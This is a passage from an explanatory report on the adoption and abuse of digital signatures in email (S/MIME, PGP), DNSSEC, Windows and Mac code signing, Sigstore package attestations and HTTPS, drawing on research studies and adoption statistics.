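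Even a recipient who looked for the certificate symbol could not always rely on it. Müller and colleagues tried to make 25 widely used mail programs show an impostor's message as validly signed by someone the recipient trusted. They succeeded with 15 of the 22 programs that supported S/MIME and 14 of the 20 that supported PGP. Their attacks exploited errors in how the programs interpreted messages and displayed the result, without breaking the cryptography.

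A forgery counted as successful only if it looked the same as a genuine signed message when the recipient opened it. Outlook and Apple Mail passed the S/MIME tests by this standard, although they showed contradictory symbols for some forged messages. Thunderbird and the iPhone's mail app failed. In either app, an attacker who had one genuine signed email from a person could forge any number of new ones, and nothing the recipient clicked on would reveal the forgery.

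Three S/MIME programs, including the Windows 10 mail app, never compared the sender's address with the address in the certificate. An attacker could sign with a genuine certificate for their own address, put someone else's address in the "From" line, and the program would display the message as signed. This required no mistake by the CA. The researchers reported the flaws to the programs' makers, so the counts describe versions from around 2018 and may not apply to current ones.

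### When an employer or state issues the keys

Organizations can take over most of the work that individuals find hard. Clark and colleagues report that S/MIME is most commonly used in organizations that act as their own CA. Some governments do the same for their employees. The US Department of Defense, for example, puts email certificates and their private keys on the identity cards of its military and civilian staff.

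This arrangement works less well outside the organization. *Mobile Encryption Gateway (MEG) for Email Encryption* (2017) points out that certificates from an employer ensure encryption between colleagues but not necessarily with outsiders. Signatures work somewhat better with outsiders, provided that the recipient's email program trusts the employer's CA.

Users also have to do some of the work themselves when certificates are issued centrally. The University of Kassel's *PKI/certificates (IT security/encryption)* states that installing and using a certificate requires knowledge of certificate management. Cologne offers certificates to its employees, including student assistants, but not to other students. At the university in the 27-year study, pairs of users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had completed the hardest steps, still left almost all of their mail to each other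 unencrypted.

Debian's volunteers, by contrast, have no employer to give them keys, and they use PGP, which is more laborious. Yet they sign their emails when they vote on project leaders and proposals because, as Müller and colleagues note, Debian relies on those signatures to establish that a vote is authentic. This suggests that central provision matters less than having a recipient who insists on a signature, though it doesn't show that ordinary users could manage without an IT department, since the volunteers are experts. An employer can require signatures from its staff, but a company that refused unsigned email from its customers would turn nearly all of them away.

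## DNSSEC: costs before benefits

With DNSSEC, domain owners and their hosting companies sign domain records, and Internet providers check the signatures. Ordinary users never handle a key or read a verification message. Yet most domains are still unsigned, so the difficulties novices had with PGP can't fully explain low adoption.

### Signing the answer to a lookup

When someone types example.de into a browser, the computer needs the numerical address of the machine that hosts the site. It sends a request to a resolver, a server usually run by the user's Internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The resolver first contacts a root server, at the top of the naming system, which refers it to the servers for .de. Those refer it to the servers for example.de, which return the address. The resolver passes the address on to the computer and keeps a copy to answer later requests.

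The original DNS had no way to check whether an answer was genuine. An attacker who gets a resolver to accept a forged answer can send everyone who relies on that resolver to the wrong machine. The first DNSSEC standard, from 1997, addressed this with signatures. The operator of example.de, for instance, makes a key pair, signs each set of records and publishes the signatures and public key with them. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley point out in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that the signatures travel with the records, so a resolver can check a stored copy as easily as a fresh one. DNSSEC therefore largely avoids the problem of carriers damaging signatures in transit.

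The resolver also has to know that the key belongs to example.de. In DNSSEC the parent zone, here .de, does the job of a CA. It publishes and signs a hash of the domain's public key, called the DS record. Checking then runs down a chain:

1. The resolver's software comes with the root's public key and uses it to check the root's signature on the hash of .de's key.
2. The resolver fetches .de's key, compares it with that hash, and uses it to check .de's signature on the hash of example.de's key.
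3. It fetches example.de's key, compares it in the same way, and uses it to check the signature on the address.

If any step fails, the resolver returns an error and the user can't reach the site. There is no warning to click past.

Most operators use two key pairs for each zone. One signs the records, and the other signs the first key. Only the second key's hash is in the parent zone, so an operator can replace the first key without involving anyone else.

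Getting the DS record into the parent zone is the awkward part for owners. The company that hosts the domain's records creates the DS record. If a different company, the registrar, sold the name, the owner has to copy the record from the host's website to the registrar's. The registrar then passes it to the registry, the organization that runs .de. A domain with signatures but no DS record is called a "secure island", and resolvers treat it as unsigned.

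### Three figures that measure different things

Published figures for DNSSEC adoption range from about half a percent to 36%. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025 about 36% of users were behind resolvers that check signatures, and about 7% of domains had a complete chain of trust. The checking rate mostly reflects decisions by Internet providers, while the signing rate depends on domain owners and their hosts.

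The lowest figure is a provisional 0.545% for September 2026, which TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* took from Cloudflare's statistics site, Radar. It is the share of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, for which the domain has DNSSEC and the user's side either encrypted the query or signaled that it understood DNSSEC. Radar calls this measure end-to-end security.

*Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights* explains that the resolver 1.1.1.1 checks signatures by default and withholds answers that fail. The share of queries that TechnologyChecker describes as "validated end to end" is so low because it also covers the last stretch, from the resolver to the user, where somebody on the network could alter an answer that the resolver had already checked.

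Of the queries that reached 1.1.1.1 that September, 10.36% were for signed domains, and 10.07% came from software that understood DNSSEC. If the two were unrelated, at least 1% of queries would have met both conditions, about twice the actual end-to-end figure. The 10.36% is doubtful because the share had stayed near 8% for more than a year before it jumped in August, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies answers.

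National figures can diverge even further. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99% of measured users in Ghana could have signatures checked, although the country's own domain, .gh, was unsigned. Pakistan has signed .pk, but CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that a scan in October 2026 found one fully validating domain among 158,561. Another 1,230 had signatures but no DS record.

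Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) made the largest recent count of signed domains in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*. They scanned 287.6 million domains under signed top-level domains such as .com and .ch.

| State of the domain | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 268.1 million | 93.2% |
| Signed, with a complete and valid chain | 15.8 million | 5.5% |
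| Signed, but no DS record in the parent zone | 3.1 million | 1.1% |
| Failing the check | 640,000 | 0.2% |

The scan covered only part of some large country domains, including .de and .nl, so its 5.5% figure doesn't necessarily conflict with APNIC's 7%. Both are well above the 0.6% to 1.0% that researchers measured in 2017.

For every 25 domains with a working chain, roughly one had a broken chain, and users whose resolvers check DNSSEC signatures could not reach it. Some of the broken domains belonged to customers of hosts that don't offer DNSSEC. For these domains, the parent zone held a DS record with no matching key, which can happen when an owner moves to a new host and forgets to remove the old record.

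Many of the 3.1 million islands had causes other than owners failing to complete the last step of setup. More than a third belonged to the website builder Wix, which may have been testing DNSSEC where a mistake could do no harm. Of the islands at Cloudflare, 37% carried a request to remove the DS record. The researchers reproduced this by turning DNSSEC on and then off for test domains.

### Why early adopters lose

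In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter modeled the economics of adopting security protocols and applied their analysis to DNSSEC. In their model, a protocol's value to each adopter depends on how many others have adopted it, while much of the cost comes upfront. The costs may therefore exceed the benefits for the first adopters, which gives people a reason to wait for others to adopt, even if universal adoption would leave everyone better off.

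In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop faces a 1 in 200 chance each year that an attacker forges the shop's address, which would cost $100,000 if it deceived every customer. DNSSEC costs $150 a year in staff time. It also adds a risk, because software has to keep renewing the DNSSEC signatures before they expire. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that renewal fails unnoticed, which would cost $20,000 if the expired signatures cut off every customer.

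Signing affects only customers whose resolvers check signatures. It protects them, but they lose access when the signatures expire. If *s* is their share of all customers, signing saves 0.005 × $100,000 × *s* and costs $150 + 0.01 × $20,000 × *s*.

| Customers behind checking resolvers | Attack losses avoided | Upkeep plus expected outage losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $160 | −$135 |
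| 36% | $180 | $222 | −$42 |
| 100% | $500 | $350 | +$150 |

The domain owner breaks even when half the customers use resolvers that check signatures, but internet providers control that share. Providers in turn depend on domain owners, because checking signatures protects a provider's customers only when they visit signed domains. When a domain's signatures are faulty, those customers can't reach the site, while customers of a competitor that doesn't check still can.

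Providers have reached different conclusions about whether to check DNSSEC signatures. In *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, reports that about 95% of users at the American provider Comcast were behind resolvers that check signatures, and that providers in India and Mongolia had been turning checking on. Others had turned it off, and the share was down to 10% in Portugal and 4% at the Norwegian provider Altibox. He comments that the case for checking is unclear to some providers.

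### When signing breaks a country's domains

The risk of an outage extends beyond careless small operators. On May 5, 2026, Germany's registry, DENIC, published bad signatures for .de during a routine key change, and many users could not reach German sites for about three hours. DENIC's *Final Report* traces the failure to its own software. DENIC keeps its signing keys in three tamper-resistant devices across two data centers. The software should have made one key pair and loaded it into all three. Instead, it made a different pair for each device and published only one of the public keys, so only about a third of the signatures passed validation.

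DENIC had tested the system and paid for an outside audit, but its test setup contained a single device, on which the error could not appear. Three monitoring tools detected the bad signatures after they went out, but the alerts were not processed correctly and nobody intervened in time.

Domains that had never used DNSSEC failed too. Before a resolver accepts an unsigned answer from example.de, it needs signed proof from .de that no DS record exists for that name. Without this rule, an attacker could defeat DNSSEC by removing the signatures and pretending the domain had none. In May many of those proofs had bad signatures, so resolvers rejected answers even from domains whose owners had chosen not to take on the risk of DNSSEC.

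Resolvers that did not check signatures kept working normally. Cloudflare's resolver limited the disruption by serving old stored answers. Then, at 22:17 UTC, almost three hours after the failure began, its engineers configured it to treat all of .de as unsigned. Other large resolvers did the same. Neuteboom and colleagues acknowledge that this step temporarily left German domains open to forgery. They judged that no user would prefer an error message to an unchecked answer, given that the fault was public and DENIC was repairing it.

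A failed key change also took down Albania's domain, .al. Cloudflare again switched off checking, and this time its resolver attached a code to each answer to disclose this, according to a summary on Cloudflare Radar's *DNS query volume from AS513*.

### The root key change of 2024 to 2026

An error at the root could do more damage than one at .de, because every chain begins with the root's key. The root's operators signed it in 2010 and planned to replace its main key in October 2017. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes why they waited another year. Some resolvers had begun reporting which root keys they trusted, but the reports were contradictory, and some listed keys that the root had never used. The root's operators spent the extra time contacting software makers and resolver operators who had not prepared, and they replaced the key in October 2018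 with few disruptions.

They had meant to repeat the exercise every three years, but the pandemic interrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff handle the key. Then a key made in 2023 had to be retired because support for the hardware protecting it was ending. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, and its partner Verisign generated the present key in 2024 and published it in January 2025. Most resolvers automatically add a new root key after seeing it validly signed by the old one for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports trusted the new key.

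The root switched to the new key on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was investigating reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's registry, JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. The two root changes suggest that operators can manage DNSSEC safely, but the 2026 change took more than two years of preparation, which few domain owners could match.

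### Discounts, defaults and automation

Ozment and Schechter considered subsidies as one way to get a protocol past its early losses, and several European registries have tried them. Misell and colleagues list yearly discounts for each signed domain of 10 Swedish kronor under .se, 0.12 euros under .eu, and one Swiss franc under .ch and .li. One franc would hardly persuade the shop owner in the example, but the discount works on registrars because they can spread the cost of signing over many domains. A registrar with 100,000 domains would save 100,000 francs a year, and it can write the signing software once for all of them.

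Six of the twenty hosts that publish the most automation records for DNSSEC are Swiss, which the researchers attribute to the discounts. But the Swiss registry also supports automation, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to the discounts.

With automation, the owner no longer has to copy the DS record by hand. The host publishes the record in the domain's own zone, and the registry or registrar copies it into the parent zone. When the key later changes, the old key signs the new record. At first setup, no trusted key exists yet, so under a 2024 standard the host also publishes the record under its own domain name, which already has a complete chain of trust.

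Registries that have automated the step include those for .ch, .cz, .li and .se. According to an APNIC post co-written by Peter Thomassen, who also co-wrote the 2024 standard, most such registries are in Europe, in places where signing and checking are both common. The registries behind .com and other generic domains need ICANN's approval before they can automate the step, and .com alone has 159.4 million names, 42% of the world's total. Engineers published guidelines in 2026 that may help win that approval. Under one of them, registries would let resolvers store a changed DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that an owner can undo a mistake quickly.

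In the invented example, suppose the host handles the signing, upkeep falls to $10, and the chance of an outage drops to 1 in 1,000. With 36% of customers behind checking resolvers, the shop's yearly cost falls from $222 to about $17, far below the $180 in avoided losses. Signing now saves the shop money, even if Internet providers change nothing.

But automating the DS record helps only if the host signs the domain. Misell and colleagues found about 303,000 domains, 0.1% of those scanned, that were ready for a registry to complete the chain automatically. The host's default setting seems to matter much more. Google Domains and the French company OVH turned DNSSEC on unless customers declined it, and about 45% of their domains had a complete chain. At GoDaddy, the largest host in the scan, with 56 million domains, the share was 0.2%. Many hosts treat DNSSEC as an advanced feature or charge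 extra for it.

### Is it still worth deploying?

Huston observes that the operators of very popular domains mostly leave them unsigned, and that only 3% of queries in his count at 1.1.1.1 were for signed names. These companies have the engineers to run DNSSEC, but he infers that they fear an outage more than an attack on their lookups, partly because their sites already have HTTPS certificates. A forged address can send a visitor to the wrong machine, but that machine normally can't produce a valid certificate for the site, so the browser will warn the visitor. Huston finds it hard to say what DNSSEC adds.

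His argument greatly changes the shop owner's sums. Suppose HTTPS cuts the loss from a forged address to $40,000. If the owner signs by hand, the attack losses avoided exactly equal the expected outage losses, so the owner gains nothing for the $150 spent on upkeep. This is true whatever share of customers use resolvers that check signatures.

Defenders reply that not everything on the Internet is a website with a certificate. Wessels and Arends mention email among the services that DNSSEC helps to secure. Neuteboom and colleagues deny that the .de outage discredits DNSSEC, and compare the technology to undersea cables, which remain important even if someone leaves them exposed to sharks. The comparison does not address the critics' main point, which is how often DNSSEC fails relative to how often it stops an attack. None of the adoption counts measures how often it stops an attack.

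A better answer to Huston is that issuing certificates itself depends on domain lookups. Before a CA issues a certificate, it uses these lookups to test whether the applicant controls the domain. An attacker who can forge the answers the CA receives may obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site, and browsers would accept it. Since March 15, 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required CAs to check DNSSEC signatures on these lookups wherever a domain has them.

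The rule gives early adopters this protection as soon as they sign their domains, even if none of their visitors has a checking resolver. If all the shop's remaining attack losses came from fraudulent certificates, signing would save the full $200 a year, slightly less than the $222 it costs to sign by hand but far more than the $17 it costs with automation. The actual saving is probably smaller, because CAs must also repeat their lookups from several points on the Internet, which stops many such attacks without DNSSEC. The rule also adds a risk for owners, because a domain with broken signatures may be unable to renew its certificate.

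Whether owners respond may depend on who in the organization is responsible for DNSSEC. Ramil Mastiyev's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*, published on CircleID, reports an August 2026 check of 905 domains in twelve sectors. It found DNSSEC on 33.8% of government domains outside the US signing mandate, 20.4% of domains of the largest cloud companies, and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. Mastiyev chose the sectors himself and the groups are small, but the ranking does not follow technical skill. He concludes that endless upkeep holds DNSSEC back more than its bad reputation does. Barbara Jantzen, who had written about that reputation and co-wrote APNIC's post on automation, replied that she was working on both problems.

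## Code signing: enforced by operating systems, abused by malware authors

Software developers have a reason to sign that most email users and domain owners lack. Windows and macOS warn users about unsigned programs or block them, which can drive customers away, so signing is common. Attigah and Igbe (2026), in *MALET & Katalina*, collected 44,457 Mac program files that no antivirus engine had flagged, and about 85% had a signature that led back to a trusted CA. The collection includes Apple's own system files and isn't a random sample, but 85% is far above the 2.8% of emails with signatures in the 27-year university study. Malware authors want to avoid the warnings too, and many of them now sign their programs.

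### From identity check to prompt

A Windows developer can apply to any of dozens of CAs. The CA checks the applicant's identity, often against government registers and company databases, and issues a certificate that names the company or person. The check is stricter for an extended validation (EV) certificate. The developer then signs the program and attaches the signature, the certificate and usually a trusted timestamp.

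When a user opens the downloaded program, Windows checks the signature, the chain of certificates and whether the CA has revoked any of them. If these checks pass, the prompt shows the publisher's name as verified. If the signature is missing or invalid, or comes from a CA that Windows doesn't trust, the prompt lists the publisher as unknown. The user can usually continue anyway.

Nobody examines the program in this process. The CA issues the certificate before the developer signs anything with it and never sees the finished files.

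### Apple's notarization and the app stores

Apple is the only CA for Mac software, and it also inspects the programs. Since macOS 10.15, developers who distribute outside the App Store have had to submit each program for notarization, an automated malware scan. Apple issues a record called a ticket for each program that passes. When a user opens a downloaded program, macOS's Gatekeeper checks its signature and notarization.

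The scan misses some malware. In July 2025, Apple notarized a program that stole passwords. Six weeks later the file appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and Apple revoked the developer's certificate the same day. Attigah and Igbe also describe a certificate linked to North Korean hackers that stayed valid for almost two years. Apple revoked it a week before any antivirus engine flagged the file signed with it, although Attigah and Igbe present the case as slow revocation.

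Most Mac malware doesn't pass Apple's checks. Of the 44,804 malicious files in the collection, 93.0% were unsigned and only 6.4% had a certificate from a trusted CA. A missing signature is therefore a useful warning sign in a Mac program, though not in an email. Attackers who use unsigned malware persuade people to override the warning, for example by disguising the malware as a free copy of commercial software.

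Phones leave users less room to override signature checks. With few exceptions, an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved. Android requires a signature on every app but has long let developers make their own certificates, so the signature shows that an update comes from the same developer as the installed version, but not who that developer is.

### Three million signed malicious files

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of code signing abuse on Windows. It covers 3,216,113 signed files, from a public malware archive and a security company, that at least three antivirus engines classed as malicious. About 1.3 million were malware, such as ransomware, and 1.9 million were adware and other "potentially unwanted programs". The signatures involved 43,286 certificates. Those on malware alone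 involved certificates from 46 certificate authorities, with holders in 114 countries.

These totals include signatures that don't work. The researchers sorted the abuse into five types, and some certificates fall under more than one:

| Type of abuse | What the attacker does | Files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Attaches a signature that doesn't match the file, often copied from another program | 1,287,115 | 20,672 |
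| Untrusted certificate | Signs with a certificate from a CA that Windows doesn't trust | 15,035 | 8,259 |
| Stolen key | Signs with a real publisher's private key | 21,991 | 284 |
| Stolen identity | Gets a certificate in the name of a real company or person | 3,070 | 193 |
| Fake identity | Gets a certificate in the name of an invented company | 1,480 | 125 |
| Trusted certificate, method unknown | One of the previous three | 1,887,730 | 22,650 |

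Windows warns users when a program's signature is invalid or its certificate is untrusted. Otherwise, a malicious program gets the same prompt as a legitimate one. About 82% of the signed malware had invalid signatures, but 228,206 malware files had certificates from trusted certificate authorities.

The study can't show whether stolen keys, stolen identities or fake identities are the main problem. The researchers relied mostly on the reasons CAs gave for revoking certificates, and could classify only 602 of the 23,252 trusted ones.

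Certificate authorities had revoked only 2,072 of the 11,797 trusted certificates used to sign malware, or 17.56%. Microsoft's verification tool, including its revocation check, still passed 91,346 of the malware files.

Comparisons with earlier research are rough because the samples differ. Zhao and colleagues write that in 2015, malware made up only 5% to 12% of known abuse, and most of the rest was adware. In their own data, malware is still only 12% of the files with trusted certificates, but about half of those certificates had signed some malware. A 2017 study of 111 certificates used on malware found that CAs had revoked 27 of them, or 24%. The 2017 sample was so small that the drop to 17.56% could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

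### Buying a certificate

Attackers can buy a code-signing certificate instead of stealing a key or deceiving a CA themselves. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading sellers in the underground trade in Windows certificates. *P wave of malicious code signing* describes how sellers have since begun to test their stock. Long before they sell a certificate, they sign harmless software with it and upload the software to a scanning service to see whether antivirus engines accept it. For that paper, researchers collected these test files and correctly predicted some of the later abuse.

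Buyers also benefit because CAs are bad at recognizing past offenders. CAs are supposed to refuse new certificates to anyone who has knowingly signed malware, but an applicant can return under a slightly different name. In one case, the CA Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates and then issued the same attacker 16 more, seven of which it eventually revoked.

Even the stricter check for EV certificates can fail. In November 2026, Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* analyzed malware signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

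CAs can also lose certificates to thieves. In April 2026, hackers got into a support worker's device at DigiCert, a leading CA, and stole certificates intended for its customers, The Hacker News reported. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, put the number at 75.

### Which files a revocation cuts off

*The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study of revocation on Windows, divided the process into three steps. Someone must promptly discover the compromised certificate, the CA must revoke it in a way that invalidates all the malware signed with it, and notice of the revocation must reach users' computers.

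When a CA revokes a certificate, it chooses the date from which the revocation applies. Windows rejects signatures timestamped after that date and accepts earlier ones, so that legitimate programs signed before a theft keep working. The revocation therefore invalidates all the malware only if the chosen date is earlier than the malware's first timestamp.

In a hypothetical example, a software company has a certificate valid from March 1, 2024, to March 1, 2025. The company signs a program in April and an update in July. A thief who has copied the key signs malware in June and again in September. All four files have timestamps. In November, the CA learns about the September malware.

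Expiry alone does not stop either piece of malware, because both files are timestamped. They still pass the check in 2026 and could pass indefinitely. Without the timestamps, they would have started to fail in March 2025. The table shows the result of a 2026 check for each revocation date the CA might have chosen.

| Revocation takes effect | April program | June malware | July update | September malware |
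|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| In November, on discovery | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Just before the September malware | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Just before the June malware | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| March 1, 2024, when the certificate began | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the CA picks the day it discovered the abuse, the revocation does not affect malware already in circulation. To stop the June malware, the CA has to know it exists and also invalidate the company's July update, which the company must then sign again and send to its customers. Revoking from the certificate's start date is safest for users. It doesn't harm honest developers if the attacker obtained the certificate by fraud, but if the key was stolen from a company, it invalidates every signature the company made with that key.

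CAs often set the revocation date too late. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malware and found the wrong date on 322 of them (23.78%), which left 2,792 malicious files valid. The error rate was similar in 2017, at 7 of 27. Finding the first misuse is hard partly because victims may not notice the theft. In the 2026 study, 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs afterwards.

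### Certificates that nobody can revoke

For some certificates, the CA can no longer set any revocation date. A CA typically issues developers' certificates from an intermediate certificate, which it has signed with its main certificate. By default, Windows accepts only revocation notices signed with that same intermediate certificate. When the intermediate certificate expires, security rules may require the CA to destroy the private key, and it can then no longer sign such a notice. The malware still passes the signature check because its timestamp dates from when the whole chain was valid.

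Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". Among 9,725 abused certificates that CAs had not revoked, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions, including 411 from CAs that had closed down. A leading CA confirmed it could not revoke some of the certificates the researchers reported. The number will grow as more intermediate certificates expire. The researchers suggest Windows should stop tying revocation notices to the certificates in the signing chain, so that a CA could replace the key it uses for notices. For now, security software has to block the malware by other means.

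### Hardware keys, shorter lifetimes and reputation

Industry rules now require developers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, such as a USB token or a cloud provider's secure device. A thief cannot simply copy the key, although one who controls the developer's computer may still be able to use it. The rules also don't stop an attacker who obtains a certificate under a false name and keeps the key in a compliant device. Small developers must pay for the token or the cloud service, and a USB token is awkward for a project that builds its software automatically on rented servers.

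Shorter certificate lifetimes, a remedy also planned for S/MIME, would do little to deter abusers, who already favor short certificates because they expect to lose them. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 84% of the certificates obtained with stolen or fake identities ran for about a year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. For developers, shorter lifetimes would mainly take up time and would add little to their fees. DigiCert charged $539 for one year and $1,536 for three, so renewing every year for three years cost only $81 more.

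Microsoft went much further with Artifact Signing, a service that issues certificates lasting 72 hours. The 2026 study, whose malware samples end in 2024, found little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company was very effective at preventing it. But Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that since at least May 2025, a criminal group the company calls Fox Tempest had been selling signatures made through the service. The group created over a thousand certificates, very probably using stolen American and Canadian identities. Its customers signed malware disguised as Microsoft Teams and other well-known programs, and some of these customers later installed ransomware.

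The 72-hour limit did not solve the problem because a timestamped signature can remain valid for years after its certificate expires. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand certificates and shut down the group's website in May 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group then tried to move its customers to another signing service.

Fox Tempest's plans cost $5,000 to $9,000, so even the cheapest was about nine times DigiCert's price for a one-year certificate. The price gap suggests that identity checks make certificates harder for criminals to get, and that a trusted signature is worth a lot to them.

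Reputation systems consider a certificate's history as well as its validity. Microsoft's version, SmartScreen, can block a program whose signature passes every other check. This puts small, honest developers who are just starting out at a disadvantage, because with a new certificate and few downloads they have no more of a record than an attacker with a new certificate. Attackers can also take over a good reputation by stealing an established company's key. One certificate in the 2026 study had signed more than 60 harmless files before it signed malware, including a sample linked to a known hacking group.

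### Signing with a login

Sigstore, which Python's developers chose to replace PGP for their own releases, removes the long-lived key. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems work. The developer's software makes a temporary key pair, and the developer logs in to an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. A CA issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that account for a short time. The software signs the file, and a public log records the certificate and signature. An automated build can also log in, and its certificate names the project and the build procedure instead of a person.

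Sigstore's certificates are free and require no hardware, so it suits small projects much better than the Windows system does. Using it still takes some work. Kalu and colleagues analyzed about 3,900 problem reports for Sigstore and four similar systems, and many concerned command-line tools, configuration and verification. Sigstore also doesn't prevent the prompts on Windows and macOS, because those systems still require a certificate from a CA they trust.

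Its main success has been in package registries such as PyPI. Projects can attach an attestation, a signed statement that records how a file was built and from what source code. Sigstore explained that PyPI projects produce attestations by default if they publish through the standard automated route, called trusted publishing. That route also removes the need for a long-lived upload password. The forum announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported in late 2024 that 20 of the top 360 packages had them. In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) counted attestations on 17% of all uploads, whereas at most 0.3% had once had usable PGP signatures. PyPI also checks each attestation on upload and rejects any that fail, as PyPI (2024) had announced. It never did this for PGP signatures.

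Estimates for 2026 of how many packages have attestations vary widely depending on which packages are counted. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the latest version of each package on PyPI, npm (for JavaScript) and two other registries, and found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6%. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted only packages that release new versions regularly. On npm, 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a roughly random selection had signed provenance. The two results are compatible because registries hold many abandoned packages that will never get an attestation. The higher figures are more relevant to the software people install.

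### Who checks the attestations

Checking at installation is much rarer. Since November 2025, the installer pnpm has offered an optional check that refuses a new version of an npm package if an earlier version had stronger evidence of its origin. The check is useful because a thief with a stolen password may upload a file without the project's usual attestation. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub projects that had turned it on.

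The check blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 popular packages failed because a maintainer had manually uploaded a security fix for a component called semver. The check therefore kept its users from installing a legitimate fix. It also needs earlier evidence to compare against, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's survey had any.

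An attestation doesn't protect users when an attacker takes over the build. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishing. According to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes on May 11, 2026, and every one had a valid attestation. The attestations correctly recorded that the files came from TanStack's build system.

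Waiting to install new releases may protect users better. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, with or without signatures. In September 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, added a safeguard for projects that hold releases for a maintainer's approval. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that a maintainer can approve such a release only after a malware scan, much as Apple scans Mac programs before notarizing them.

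## Two schemes that spread: HTTPS and DKIM

Most Internet users rely on two signing schemes every day without having to do anything. HTTPS lets a browser check that it has reached the site named in the address bar, and DKIM lets a mail service check which domain sent a message. Both use the same kinds of keys and signatures as PGP, S/MIME and DNSSEC, so the cryptography can't explain why they spread and the others did not.

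### What HTTPS signs

When a browser opens an HTTPS site, the server sends a certificate for its domain name and uses its private key to sign data from that connection. The browser checks the signature and the chain of certificates. The two computers then encrypt everything they exchange, and the connection fails if anyone alters the data on the way. HTTPS therefore avoids the trouble that S/MIME has with mail servers and mailing lists. But nobody signs the page itself, so a reader who saves a copy can't later prove which site it came from.

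Browsers have supported HTTPS since the 1990s, but for years sites used it mostly for shopping and banking. Portnoy and Warren (2026) recall in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that a certificate could cost thousands of dollars. Site owners also had to install and renew it by hand. According to TechSpot, only 14% of the top million sites used HTTPS in 2013.

### Free certificates and pressure from browsers

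Let's Encrypt, a CA that opened to the public in December 2015, removed the fee for a certificate and most of the work of getting one. The site's owner or hosting company runs a program such as Certbot, which makes a key pair and requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt sets a task that only someone in control of the domain can complete, such as publishing a given value on the site. It checks the result from its own data center and from several other points on the Internet, then issues the certificate without verifying the owner's identity. The program installs the certificate and renews it before it expires.

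According to ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, the service issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and its billionth in 2020. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) reports that it served over 750 million websites by November 2026. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026) put its share at 60.7% of all websites in January 2026. From February 2027, its certificates will last 64 days by default, down from 90 (Newsroom America, *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027*, 2026). Few website owners would accept such frequent renewals if they had to do them by hand.

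Meanwhile, browser makers made plain HTTP less attractive. In 2016, Chrome stopped sharing users' locations with plain HTTP pages, and the major browsers offered HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections. In 2017, Chrome began marking HTTP pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

Firefox users loaded 27% of pages over HTTPS in 2013 and 78% in 2023 (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023, *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let's Encrypt*). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where trusted certificates are hard to get. For public sites alone, the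 HTTPS share was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

Free certificates, the labels and the restricted features all arrived within about three years, so traffic figures can't isolate the effect of free certificates. Larger sites had started moving to HTTPS before Let's Encrypt opened. Its director, Josh Aas, wrote in *A Note from our Executive Director*, "We can't claim all the credit for that" (Aas, 2025).

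### Why Chrome dropped the padlock
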